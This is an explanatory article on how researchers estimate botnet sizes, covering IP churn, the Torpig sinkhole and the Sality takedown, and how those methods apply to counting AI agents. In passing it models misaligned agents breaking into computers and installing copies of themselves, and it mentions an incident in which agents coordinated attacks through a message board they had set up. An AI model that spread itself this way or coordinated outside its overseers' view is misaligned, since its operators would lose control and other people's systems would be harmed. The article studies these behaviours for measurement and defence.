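# Botnet size estimation methods and what they teach about counting AI agents

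## Bots, AI agents and what a population count means

A botnet is a set of malware-infected machines, called bots, that take orders from one remote operator. Operators use botnets to send spam, steal passwords, flood websites with traffic, and rent out the internet connections of infected devices without their owners' knowledge. Security researchers have tried for two decades to estimate the size of particular botnets, and their published figures have often been wrong by a factor of ten. Their methods are now of interest for counting AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. Agents can run for long periods with nobody watching, and no register lists them all, so researchers have to estimate their number from the traces they leave, as with bots.

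### How bots receive their orders

In a centrally run botnet, every bot connects to a command server, which the operator uses to send orders. Zarfoss (2007), in *A Scalable Architecture for Persistent Botnet Tracking*, tracked hundreds of such botnets and described how a computer joins one. An infected machine scans the internet for computers with a known flaw and makes one run a few lines of attack code. That code downloads a larger program, which finds the command server, often by looking up a domain name, and then connects, giving a password if one is required. Most of the malware Zarfoss collected used Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old protocol for group conversation, so the bots gathered in a chat channel. The channel's topic line usually held an order for new bots, and the operator typed any further orders.

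Central control is still common. *Joint operation by police and NCSC takes down major botnet* (Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC, 2026) reports action against 200 servers that controlled at least 17 million devices. Krebs on Security (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, describes a botnet of television boxes. Investigators concluded that the Chinese manufacturer had installed the malware before selling them, and Google went to court to take down the domains and servers behind the botnet. A command server is one kind of contact point, a server that every member of a population contacts in normal operation, so whoever runs or watches one is well placed to count the members.

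A peer-to-peer botnet has no such server. One example is Sality, which first appeared in 2003 and which police and security companies disrupted on 31 August 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* (2026) says its bots "communicate directly with each other to share commands". CrowdStrike, which ran the technical side of the operation, explains the mechanism in *Peer Pressure* (2026). Each bot kept a limited list of other infected machines that could be reached from the public internet. Every 40 minutes it checked whether they still answered, and it eventually dropped those that did not. Orders spread from machine to machine along these lists. A researcher counting the members has to follow the same lists, but most Sality machines sat behind firewalls or routers that block contact from outside.

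### Addresses in one household

An IP address is the number to which the internet delivers data. Researchers can identify the members of most botnets only by IP address, as Böck, Levin and colleagues point out in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (2023). It is a poor identifier, as the example of a single household shows.

A family might have a laptop, a phone and a television box, all online through one router. The internet provider assigns the router a public address through the Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol (DHCP), which hands out addresses from a pool and later takes them back. The router gives each device a private address that works only inside the home. When the laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's private address with the public one, records which device made the request, and passes the reply back. This replacement is called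 network address translation (NAT). If all three devices visit a website, it records three visits from one address.

Now suppose that malware infects the laptop and the television box, and that the provider gives the router a new address every night. On Monday the command server records one address for two bots. By Sunday it has recorded seven addresses. If someone also takes the laptop to a café, the total reaches eight. The address count has then risen from half the true number of bots to four times the true number, although the same two devices are infected. Some providers do change addresses this often. Böck and colleagues cite measurements in which Telefonica in Spain reassigned about 90 per cent of its addresses at exact 24-hour intervals, while Bell Canada followed no discernible schedule.

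Address churn, in which one machine uses a series of addresses, inflates a count. Address sharing, in which several machines use one address, including through VPNs, proxies and cloud gateways, deflates it. The two effects need not cancel out. *Counting tells you if you are making progress* (Kulawiec, 2007), a post to a mailing list for network operators, quotes Sean Donelan, who concluded that one network may look more infected than another merely because it manages its address pool differently. Researchers therefore correct for churn separately for each autonomous system, a network that one organisation runs with its own address policy.

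A longer observation window, the period over which a researcher pools sightings into one count, lets address churn inflate the count more. In an early case, *Dynamic IP Addresses*, from the internet-measurement group CAIDA, gives a maximum of about 180,000 addresses in any two hours for one set of infected computers, and more than 4 million over roughly a week. Some of that growth must have come from computers joining or leaving the infected population during the week. CAIDA suspected that much of it was the same computers under new addresses, and proposed looking for blocks of addresses with a high weekly total and a low two-hour maximum.

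### What an AI agent is made of

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To act on anything, it needs surrounding software, the harness, which supplies its tools, instructions, memory and control loop. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents may do, describes this loop. The harness gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model returns a tool call, such as reading an email or making a bank transfer. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model signals that the task is complete. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all the code and configuration outside the model, including the rules for starting helper agents, or subagents, and for choosing which model handles which part of a task.

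The harness runs on a host machine, which may be a laptop, a rented server or a short-lived container in a data centre. The model commonly runs on its provider's servers, where it serves many agents at once. An agent remains the same agent from one day to the next mostly because of a set of stored files. For agents built like OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists these as the agent's personality, tools and capabilities, typically in a handful of text files, plus its credentials and permissions. Someone can move the agent to another computer by copying those files and starting the harness there.

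The main difference for counting is that a bot is a machine, while an AI agent is not tied to one. A bot cannot be in two places, and it stops being a bot when someone removes the malware. An agent can share its host with other agents, move to a new host, or stop running for 23 hours a day and resume unchanged.

A loosely supervised agent has an owner who seldom checks what it does. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) models a kind of office assistant that easily becomes one. The assistant watches its owner's inbox and starts up when an email, a calendar invitation or a scheduled event arrives. It processes the event and stores something about it in memory, and the owner may not speak to it until much later. How closely an agent is supervised depends more on its owner's habits than on its software. Two identical copies of this assistant could send the same traffic even if one owner reads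 everything it writes and the other has not checked for months. A count of agents is therefore only an upper limit on the number that are loosely supervised, and estimating that number requires evidence about how owners behave.

### Footprint and live population

Members of a botnet come and go, so there is more than one correct answer to how big it is. Rajab and colleagues (2007) named the two main answers in the chapter *Size Matters, But What Does It Mean?* of their study of IRC botnets. A botnet's footprint is all the machines that have belonged to it over a stated period, which shows how far the infection has spread. Its live population is the bots active at the same moment, which shows how many machines would carry out an order given now.

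Rajab and colleagues measured both the footprint and the live population of botnets. They collected malware for 300 days, worked out from each sample how its bots identified themselves, and built trackers that imitated the bots. The trackers logged whatever the server announced about each channel's members, and the data covered 472 chat channels. The footprint was the number of distinct identities seen over the whole period, and the live population was the number present at the same time.

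About half of the botnets announced their members, and Rajab and colleagues measured the size of these in three ways, with very different results. The largest footprints exceeded 450,000 bots when counted by user ID and were around 100,000 when counted by IP address, while live populations were usually a few thousand. These figures span many botnets and may not describe the same one, but the gap is also clear within a single botnet, which had 48,500 members over the tracking period and never more than 3,000 at once. Rajab and colleagues attribute the small live populations to the limited capacity of the command servers and to rapid turnover. Live populations also vary by time of day because bots go offline when people switch off their computers, so a reported live population should include the time of day or state whether it is a peak or an average.

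Rajab and colleagues logged 1,153,371 IDs but only 426,279 addresses across all the botnets, although address churn should produce more addresses than IDs. This is partly because operators ordered their bots to clone themselves. A cloned bot stays on the same machine but opens another connection, under another name, to the same server or a different one. Rajab and colleagues found such orders in 20 botnets with a combined footprint of nearly 130,000 bots. The orders produced 2,383,500 clones, about 18 for every bot, not counting clones created only to overwhelm a server. Operators also ordered bots to move temporarily from one botnet to another, so one machine could appear in several lists.

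Two more causes probably added to the surplus of IDs over addresses. Much of the malware in Zarfoss's collection built a bot's nickname from a fixed label or country code followed by random digits or letters. A bot that drew new digits each time it reconnected would produce several IDs from one address. Address sharing also adds to the surplus, since ten infected computers in an office have ten IDs but one public address. Rajab and colleagues did not estimate how much each cause contributed, and they did not correct either total for churn or for overlap between botnets, so the number of infected machines could be lower than both totals.

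Counts are more accurate when the malware gives each bot a better identifier than its address. Torpig, a later botnet, did so, and comparison with those identifiers showed that counting daily addresses overstated its size by 36.5 per cent. In other cases the choice of identifier hardly matters. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) covers nearly a year of thefts by one password-stealing program and counts its victims as 352,906 computer names, 384,781 hardware IDs and 364,057 addresses, all within ten per cent of each other. Churn may have had little effect because a program that copies passwords doesn't have to stay connected for months. Alternatively, churn and sharing may have happened to offset each other.

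For long-lived botnets, the length of the counting window affects the total more than anything else. SocksEscort sold access to infected home and office routers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware* (2026) reports that it had offered about 369,000 addresses since the summer of 2020, but its list for February 2026 held about 8,000 routers. The gap is wider for Sality. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) relays Europol's figures of more than 11 million addresses to date and up to one million infected machines at the peak, while CrowdStrike put the machines within the operator's reach at over 15,000. These figures don't contradict each other. The 11 million includes computers scrapped years ago, each perhaps counted under dozens of addresses, so as an estimate of the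 botnet's size in 2026 it would be several hundred times too high.

### What to count as one agent

Botnet researchers agree that the unit to count is the infected machine, with IDs and addresses as stand-ins, but there is no agreed unit for counting AI agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) defines a population as a set of active AI systems and a unit as one such system. Machines, processes and API calls (single requests to a model) do not count as units. Moving or restarting a system adds to the population only if it results in an additional active system. A controller and its internal subagents are one unit "when they act as one system".

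Crawley and Tanaka study agents that spread by acquiring computers and starting more agents, so their definition counts a new system as part of the population only if it can help add others. A census has to drop this condition because it would exclude agents such as an assistant that sorts its owner's mail. The rest of the definition does not depend on the condition and works for agents that have owners.

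Four cases show how much hangs on the unit. In each of them the observation window is one week.

Suppose a small firm runs five AI agents on one rented server with a fixed address. Each agent has its own files and its own job, such as handling invoices or customer mail, so they count as five active systems. A botnet count would include that server only once even if it held five pieces of malware, so applying the same method to agents would undercount them in this case.

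If a freelancer moves an agent from one rented server to another midweek, an observer who counts machines or IP addresses over that week will record two agents. There is still only one, because it has the same files, memory and owner. But if the freelancer forgets to switch off the old copy and both keep working, there are two.

A third agent runs once a day for ten minutes, on a home computer whose provider changes the address every night. Over the week it uses seven addresses and starts seven processes, but it adds only one to the footprint. Whether to count it in the live population is less clear, because Crawley and Tanaka do not say how long a system can go without running and still be active. Their N(t), the number of units at time t, makes most sense if an agent counts only while it runs. On that reading, a million such agents starting at random times would have an average live population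 of about 7,000. If they all started at eight in the morning, the live population would be a million for ten minutes and zero for the rest of the day.

In the last case, a controller starts 50 subagents on its own host, and all of them finish within the hour. Crawley and Tanaka's rule gives a count of one, but the software may not distinguish the controller from its subagents. In the coding system that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes, the main agent and every subagent are instances of the same class, so a log of instances would show 51. If each subagent takes 20 steps, a count of API calls would be at least 1,000.

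| Case, over one week | Host machines | Public addresses | Agent processes started | Active systems: footprint | Active systems: live at a typical moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on one host | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One agent moved between two hosts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One agent that wakes daily | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| One controller with 50 subagents for an hour | 1 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 0 |
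| All four together | 5 | 11 | 65 | 8 | 6 |

The weak point in the definition is the phrase about acting as one system, because Crawley and Tanaka give no test for it. They cite OpenAI's use of about 10,000 simultaneous agents on a single mathematical problem as evidence of how large populations have become, but agents that pool their findings on one problem could well count as one system. A workable test is to count a subagent as part of its controller if it takes work only from that controller, reports only to it, and ends when it ends. Under this test, the agents in the 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face would be counted individually, because they coordinated attacks through a message board they had set up themselves.

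An estimate of loosely supervised agents should count active systems, fold in subagents that pass this test, and state the time window. Reporting the number of subagents alongside the estimate is also useful, because fifty subagents can put far more load on a website than one agent does.

### Decisions that depend on the number

Cleaning up a botnet requires knowing its footprint. Once Sality was under control, the Shadowserver Foundation began working with internet providers to find infected machines and warn their owners, including owners whose machines were off that day. Website operators preparing for a flood of traffic need to know the botnet's peak live population. The same distinction applies to AI agents. If someone finds a security flaw in a popular harness, the number of owners to alert is a footprint, which includes those whose agents are inactive. Computing capacity and the harm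 agents could do by acting together at once depend on the live population.

Crawley and Tanaka's paper gives another reason to care about the live population, though a theoretical one. They model misaligned agents that break into computers and install more agents there. In each time interval, a fraction μ of the agents lose access or are shut down by defenders. A successful break-in adds κ new agents for each existing one. If every agent works alone and succeeds with probability q, the population grows when κq is greater than μ and shrinks when it is smaller. In this case, the population's size doesn't affect whether it grows, because doubling the population doubles both gains and losses.

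Collaboration changes this. If all N agents work on one shared attempt, the probability of success p(N) rises with N, and the expected change in each interval is

N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

A small population can then die out while a larger one, made up of identical agents, grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. To obtain p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree costs a multiple of the one before, and resolves a constant share of the cases that have failed so far. If a test group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, a group of N agents succeeds with probability

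p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

where β, the collaboration gain, sets how fast failures become rarer as agents join. The population starts to grow where p(N) reaches μ/κ, which happens at

critical N = N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In the worked example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, growth requires 20 per cent, and β is 0.035, so the critical population is about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population bound to shrink and might wrongly conclude that 500 would also be safe.

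The threshold of 463 illustrates the mechanism and is not a prediction. If the agents duplicate some of one another's work, so that useful effort grows as N to the power 0.72, the threshold rises to 1,714. Crawley and Tanaka also fitted β to published scores for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark of exploiting known software flaws, and obtained values from 0.025 to 0.069. In the same example, those values give thresholds from about 1,780 down to about 90. Each fit rests on three data points, and the benchmark does not test whether agents can install more agents. The model also assumes that the supply of computers to take over never runs short and that a larger population is no easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka state that the model does not establish whether any existing population is near a threshold.

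Even in a sketch of a model like this one, N must be the live population of agents that work together, not the total of all agents on the internet. A million mail assistants that never cooperate gain nothing from their numbers. Measurements of how success rises with the number of agents must also use the same definition of an agent as the real-world counts they are compared with. Ten controllers with 50 subagents each are 10 agents by Crawley and Tanaka's definition but 510 if every process is counted, and those totals fall on opposite sides of 463.

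## Choose where to observe: how agent traffic differs from bot traffic

Nobody can observe every member of a botnet or every AI agent, so a count starts with choosing a server, network or computer from which to observe some of them. This choice is often easy for a botnet because researchers can find its command server by examining the malware, but AI agents share no equivalent server. Following one bot and one agent through a day shows where each leaves traces and who could record them.

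### One bot over a day

An IRC bot of the kind that Zarfoss tracked might run on a laptop that its owner switches on at eight in the morning. The bot starts with the laptop, connects to the command server and picks up an order to scan from the chat channel. For the next few hours it tries thousands of internet addresses, most of which don't answer. When it finds a computer with a flaw it can exploit, it infects that computer and reports the success in the channel.

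In the afternoon the operator orders the bots in the channel to send spam. The bot downloads a message and a list of recipients, contacts one mail server after another, and reports how many messages it delivered. Between orders it does little except answer the short messages the command server sends to check that the connection still works. At eleven the owner shuts the laptop and the bot drops out of the channel. The next morning it may have a new IP address, but it contacts the same command server.

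That day, the bot sent small, regular control messages to the command server, where anyone watching the server could record them. It also sent scans and spam to thousands of strangers, any of whom could log the laptop's address.

### One agent over a day

For comparison, suppose a copy of OpenClaw runs on a home computer and calls a commercial model. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes its central program, the gateway, which runs on the owner's machine and connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. The owner, on a train, messages the agent to ask it to find a hotel. The messaging service passes the request to the gateway, which adds the chat history, the agent's skills and a list of permitted tools, and sends everything to the model provider. The agent searches the web and visits several hotel and review sites, calling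 the model again after each step, then replies through the messaging service.

One message from an owner can therefore cause many calls to the model. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding sessions with Claude and Codex, found that agents took about 8 steps and made about 11 tool calls per request on average. Most steps followed a tool's result rather than a new message from the user.

The agent also works when nobody has written to it. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, describes OpenClaw's heartbeat, a scheduler that works through a checklist every 30 minutes by default. If the owner has installed the Moltbook skill, the checklist includes fetching a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and following them, which may mean reading the feed and posting a comment. The gateway may also check a server for software updates. All this continues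 overnight if the computer stays on.

Suppose the owner makes five requests in the day. At *TraceLab*'s average, these lead to about 40 model calls, though personal errands may need fewer steps than coding. The heartbeat fires 48 times, and if each firing needs at least one model call, the heartbeat starts more than half of the day's calls.

| | Bots of one malware family | Personal AI agents |
|---|---|---|
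| Common destination | The command server, or other bots | None; they use model providers, messaging services and websites that are open to the public |
| Protocol | Particular to the family, even where it builds on a public one such as IRC | Mostly ordinary encrypted web traffic |
| Kind of address | Mainly home and office connections | Home connections, rented servers and data centres |
| Timing | Regular contact with the server; attacks start together when an order arrives | Scheduled wake-ups, plus bursts after a message from the owner |
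| Volume per member | A trickle when idle, thousands of connections during an attack | Anything from dozens to many thousands of requests a day, depending on the task |
| Stability of identity | Addresses change; some families give each bot a lasting ID | Files, memory and accounts last, but outsiders rarely see them |
| Lifetime | Until someone removes the malware or scraps the machine | Until the owner deletes it; some agents exist for a single task |
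| Uniformity of software | Nearly identical copies | Many combinations of harness, model and skills |

The difference in destination matters most for counting. Ordinary users have no reason to connect to a botnet's command server, so apart from a few researchers and stray scanners, anything that connects and uses the right protocol is a bot. An observer there still has to work out how many machines the addresses represent, but has little trouble telling which connections belong to the botnet.

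AI agents share their destinations with ordinary users and with programs that aren't agents, such as a shop's script that sends product descriptions to a model for translation. An observer must first decide which traffic comes from agents, and a mistake there can distort the total more than address churn does. The observer also can't simply list the destinations that one kind of agent uses. OpenClaw works with any model, and *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) found at least 5,705 skills in OpenClaw's public registry, so two copies may contact almost entirely different services. Moltbook's instruction file is an exception because mainly agents have a reason to visit it every half hour, but its traffic includes only agents whose owners installed the Moltbook skill.

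### What each observer sees and misses

A model provider has the fullest view of any outside party. It receives the account, time and text of each call, including tool results, so it can usually tell an agent at work from a person chatting. It can also compare how often the owner writes with how often the agent runs by itself, which is evidence about supervision that a website or an internet provider lacks.

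Counting accounts is a poor way to count agents, though. One company's account may serve hundreds of agents, and adding up the providers' totals would count an agent more than once if it uses several providers. Other users go through a commercial relay such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, so the model provider may know only the relay as its customer. OpenRouter supplied 90 days of usage data for *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025).

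Model providers cannot observe an agent that uses a local model. Its owner downloads the model once, and the harness then sends each call to another program on the same computer. In an experiment reported in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues, 2026), agents made 30,118 calls to a copy of the small open model Llama 3.2 on the researchers' own test system, and no outside provider received any of them. If such an agent browses the web or messages its owner, that traffic still leaves the machine, so a website operator or internet provider could observe the agent.

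How much a harness maker sees depends on where the harness runs. A company that runs both the harness and the model in its own data centres can count its agents from its own records. OpenClaw's makers have no such records, because the software stores its data on the owner's machine and the owner doesn't connect to the agent through a central server. They can observe downloads, update checks and visits to the skill registry, but they miss products that other companies have built from the code. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes building such products as a frequent practice with influential open-source agents.

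Website operators record a visitor's address, the name its software gives, and what it does on the site. Even an honest agent may reveal little about whom it works for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that the website deals with an intermediary that hides the user. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7 per cent of the legitimate agent sessions that the security company Arkose Labs observed between July and September carried no verified identity. That percentage excludes any agents that Arkose mistook for people.

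Some sessions are hard to label as agent or human. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe sessions that pass from a person to an agent and back, as when a shopper browses a store and then leaves the checkout to an assistant. Such a session could be counted as an agent visit, a human visit or both. A website operator also can't observe agents that never come to the site, and an agent that only sorts mail or edits files may not visit any websites.

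Encryption prevents an internet provider from reading what a home agent sends, but the provider can still see which addresses its customer contacts and the size and timing of the packets. Classifiers can infer some of the agent's behaviour from this information. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (Nair and Kurup, 2026) summarises measurements by the network equipment company Cisco. The median connection to an AI model lasted 1,292 milliseconds, about twice as long as an ordinary web connection, and moved data at about a tenth of the rate. About 9 per cent of the AI connections sent more data than they received, compared with 0.5 per cent of other connections.

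Those differences help detect the use of AI models, but they don't distinguish agents from people talking to chatbots, who also create such connections. If the agent runs in its maker's data centre, the home internet provider sees only the owner's conversation with it. The agent's web visits come from the data centre, where many agents may share the same addresses.

The owner of a host machine can count its agents directly by listing the running programs and the folders that hold each agent's files. This is the only view that includes idle agents and those with local models. But it covers only one machine, or one company's machines, so estimating a wider population requires a survey of a representative sample of hosts. Cloud companies own many hosts, but they don't normally inspect the programs customers run on them.

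Outsiders can sometimes find agent software by scanning the internet. OpenClaw's gateway should accept connections only from its own machine, yet many owners expose it to the internet, by mistake or on purpose. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification of AI agents, cites checks from late March 2026 that found more than 500,000 exposed copies. That figure is closer to a count of agents than any traffic statistic is, but it omits every properly configured gateway. It also counts installations rather than agents, and *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) describes how one gateway distributes messages among several agents. Some exposed copies may also be abandoned and inactive.

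### What published traffic figures measure

The best-known figure for bot traffic comes from Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for websites. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that more than 20 per cent of the web is behind Cloudflare's network. PPC Land's *Bots now outnumber humans on the web* (2026) reports that, by Cloudflare's count, bots made 57.4 per cent of requests for HTML, the main document of a web page, in the seven days to 5 June 2026. "Bot" here means any automated program, infected or not. Cloudflare scores each request from 1 to 99 for how likely it is to come from a person and, according to its *Bot classes*, counts requests scoring below 30 as automated.

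Counting only HTML requests makes a large difference to the bot share. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used figures for all requests from the same Cloudflare service and found a bot share of 35.2 per cent later in June. A likely reason is that a person's browser also fetches the images, scripts and fonts on a page, while many automated programs fetch only the text. Each human page view then adds dozens of requests to the count of all requests but only one to the count of HTML requests.

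Neither percentage measures AI agents, but SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed the whole 57.4 per cent to them. Rynne Whitnah, an engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?*, objected that much of it is probably web scraping and search-engine indexing, which are far older than AI agents. PPC Land's figures support the objection. In 2025 people made 43.5 per cent of HTML requests, almost the same as the 42.6 per cent in June 2026, and AI bots of every kind made only 4.2 per cent.

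Most AI crawling doesn't come from personal agents either. TechnologyChecker attributes 47.6 per cent of AI crawler requests in the third quarter of 2026 to collecting training data and 3.7 per cent to responding to user actions. Another 38.9 per cent had mixed purposes, so the share that served users could be higher. An agent that operates an ordinary browser may not appear in these figures.

A change in classification can also look like growth. Bots' share of all requests averaged 35.2 per cent from 1 to 23 September 2026 and 39.6 per cent for the rest of the month. TechnologyChecker suspected that Cloudflare had changed what it counts as automated, because the share rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Anthropic's share of requests from verified bots rose from under 2.6 per cent in May to 12.7 per cent in June, probably because Cloudflare had begun to recognise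 one of Anthropic's programs.

HUMAN Security, which sells protection against fraud and unwanted bots, publishes narrower figures in *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), covering agents that its customers' websites encounter, most of them built into browsers. The company identifies agents from their behaviour, the name their software gives and, in some cases, data from website publishers. It warns that the figures may miss some browser-based agents because they closely resemble human visitors. In April, Perplexity's browser Comet made 48 per cent of the agent requests. By October, according to Rijo's *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (2026), Comet's share was 3.6 per cent and Muse, Meta's personal agent, had 59 per cent.

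Comet may not have lost any users. Its share would have fallen by that much if its traffic had stayed constant while total agent traffic grew about thirteenfold. Such growth is conceivable. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an earlier HUMAN report in which traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose by 7,851 per cent in a year, or almost eightyfold. Neither a share nor a growth rate gives the number of agents.

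DataDome, another seller of bot protection, publishes totals, but it defines agents much more broadly. *The AI Traffic Report* (DataDome, 2026) counts 7.9 billion "AI agent" requests in January and February across more than 400 businesses. Meta-ExternalAgent, a crawler that gathers training data, was the largest source in February, with nearly a quarter of the traffic from the top agents. DataDome also found 16.4 million requests from other programs that falsely used that crawler's name. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives a total of nearly 25 billion requests for the third quarter, 41.5 per cent more than in the quarter before.

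*Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about half of DataDome's third-quarter traffic came from Meta. That is close to HUMAN's 59 per cent for Muse in October, but DataDome's figure also includes Meta's crawlers. Two of these already made up about 39 per cent of the traffic from the company's top agents in February, so much of DataDome's half may have nothing to do with Muse. The two companies also have different customers, and a firm that protects many shops will record more shopping agents than one that protects banks.

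### Why requests do not convert into agents

If a group of websites receives 10 million requests from agents in a day, those requests could come from 1,000 agents making 10,000 each or from 100,000 agents making 100 each. To estimate the number of agents from the total, an observer needs a separate estimate of how many requests the average agent makes.

With real data, two more unknowns enter the calculation:

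number of agents = (R × a) / (r × c)

Here R is the number of requests the observer recorded, and a is the share of them that came from agents. r is the average number of web requests per agent over the same period, and c is the share of agents' web requests that reached this observer.

DataDome's 25 billion requests in a quarter come to about 270 million a day. This illustration assumes that half came from agents and that agents send a tenth of their web requests to DataDome's customers. The formula then gives 13.5 million agents if the average agent makes 100 requests a day, but only 135,000 if it makes 10,000. An error in a or c would also change both results.

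The range of 100 to 10,000 is plausible. An IBM researcher estimated that a research agent makes about 20 searches per question, while SiliconANGLE suggests that a chatbot asked to find a pair of shoes may search up to 5,000 websites. In *TraceLab*'s data, the average coding session contained about 9 requests from the user, but one session in a hundred had 137 or more. When a few heavy users create much of the traffic, a small sample of agents can easily give the wrong average.

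An observer who estimates the average number of requests per agent from the traffic itself will overestimate it, because the most active agents send a disproportionate share of the requests. If 90 agents make 100 requests each and 10 make 10,000 each, the total is 109,000 and the true average is 1,090. If the observer picks requests at random and looks up how active each sender was, 92 per cent of the picks lead to one of the 10 heavy agents, and the average comes out at about 9,180. Dividing the total by that figure gives 12 agents instead of 100. To avoid this error, the observer has to sample agents at random, which requires some list of agents to begin with.

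The number of model calls also depends on how subagents cooperate. Lamagna and colleagues, whose measurement software is called AgenTraffic, gave teams of four subagents the same set of tasks and ran each of three arrangements 500 times. On average, the subagents made 14 calls per run when they took turns, 16 when one proposed a solution and the rest reviewed it simultaneously, and 30 when they all exchanged messages with one another. Each team is one agent under the definition used for the count, because its subagents work only for their controller. But an observer who divided calls by a fixed number per agent would find about twice as many agents in the last arrangement as in the first.

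Counting simultaneous calls fails for a similar reason. Calls never overlapped when the subagents took turns, but up to four were in progress together in the review arrangement and up to five when everyone exchanged messages. Lamagna and colleagues found that an exponential distribution fitted the gaps between calls badly in all three arrangements. The gaps would follow that distribution if calls arrived independently, as traffic engineers often assume. With simultaneous reviewers, more than half of the gaps were shorter than 50 milliseconds, because the controller sent several calls at once. An observer who assumed independence could mistake such a burst for several agents. These numbers come from one small model and one framework, so other systems will produce different ones.

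Converting request counts to agent counts works better when every agent makes the request on a fixed schedule. An OpenClaw agent that follows Moltbook's half-hourly instructions and runs all day fetches the file 48 times, so 4.8 million fetches in a day would imply 100,000 such agents. But schedules change. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, which appeared two months before *Form Without Function*, describes visits about every four hours, or six a day. At that rate, the same number of fetches would mean 800,000 agents.

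## Count at a server that every member contacts

The most direct way to count a botnet is to take the place of its command server and log every bot that connects. A server that does this is called a sinkhole. Bots typically find their command server by looking up a domain name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into IP addresses, so whoever controls the name can direct the bots to a sinkhole without breaking into anything. If the botnet's operators already hold the name, a court or a registrar (a company that sells domain names) may be able to redirect it. If they haven't registered it yet, anyone can buy it for a few dollars.

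### The Torpig takeover

In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues describe buying domain names that bots in the Torpig botnet were about to contact. Torpig stole passwords and bank details from Windows computers. Each bot calculated a domain name from the current week and year and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz in turn. If all three failed, it calculated another name from the day's date, and after that it tried a few names stored in its configuration. Every bot with a correct clock calculated the same names, so the operators only had to register the next one and wait. Anyone who had worked out the calculation from the malware's code could do the same.

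The operators usually registered only the .com name, and not far in advance. Stone-Gross and colleagues bought the .com and .net names for the three weeks from 25 January 2009, using two registrars and two hosting companies as a precaution. The first 359 bots made contact on 19 January, almost a week early, probably because their clocks were wrong. On 31 January, an abuse complaint led to the suspension of the researchers' .com names, but the count continued through the .net names.

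A Torpig bot uploaded stolen data every 20 minutes. If it received no reply in Torpig's own format, it would move on to the .biz name, which the criminals held. To keep the bots, the sinkhole therefore answered each upload with the short message that Torpig's real server used to acknowledge data. The bots kept coming back for ten days, until 4 February, when the criminals used Mebroot, the program that had installed Torpig, to send out a new version that calculated different names.

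Registering domain names in advance isn't always affordable. Stone-Gross and colleagues note that newer versions of Conficker, a worm from the same period, generated 50,000 names a day. Registering them all would have cost at least $91.3 million a year.

### 182,800 bots behind 1.2 million addresses

Each Torpig upload included an ID that the malware calculated from the model and serial number of the computer's hard disk. The ID stayed the same when the computer restarted or received a new IP address. Stone-Gross and colleagues recorded 180,835 different IDs over the ten days.

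The researchers then checked whether each ID belonged to only one machine. If it did, the Windows version, regional settings, and Torpig build and version in its uploads should never have changed. These details changed in 2,079 cases, which suggested that different computers had the same ID. Counting each distinct combination of ID and these details as one machine raised the total to 182,914.

Finally, they removed visitors that weren't victims. Forty had the disk IDs of standard virtual machines, the simulated computers in which researchers often run malware, and another 74 sent requests that no Torpig bot could have produced. That left 182,800 bots. During the same ten days, 1,247,642 IP addresses contacted the server, or 6.8 per bot. This error is much larger than the 36.5 per cent for daily counts of the same botnet because the count covers ten days rather than one.

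The two totals also grew differently. New addresses averaged 4,690 an hour, and their total rose in almost a straight line for as long as the sinkhole ran. New bots averaged 705 an hour, but more than three-quarters of them appeared in the first 48 hours. Most existing members of a population show up within a few days, so if an observer has only addresses and the total is still rising steadily after a week, much of the rise is probably churn.

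Some of the growth, however, came from new infections. A newly infected machine had not yet received a configuration file, and its first upload showed this. Stone-Gross and colleagues used these uploads to estimate that 49,294 machines joined during the ten days, more than a quarter of the footprint.

The number of addresses per bot varied widely between countries:

| Country | Addresses | Bots | Addresses per bot |
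|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.90 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.24 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.35 |
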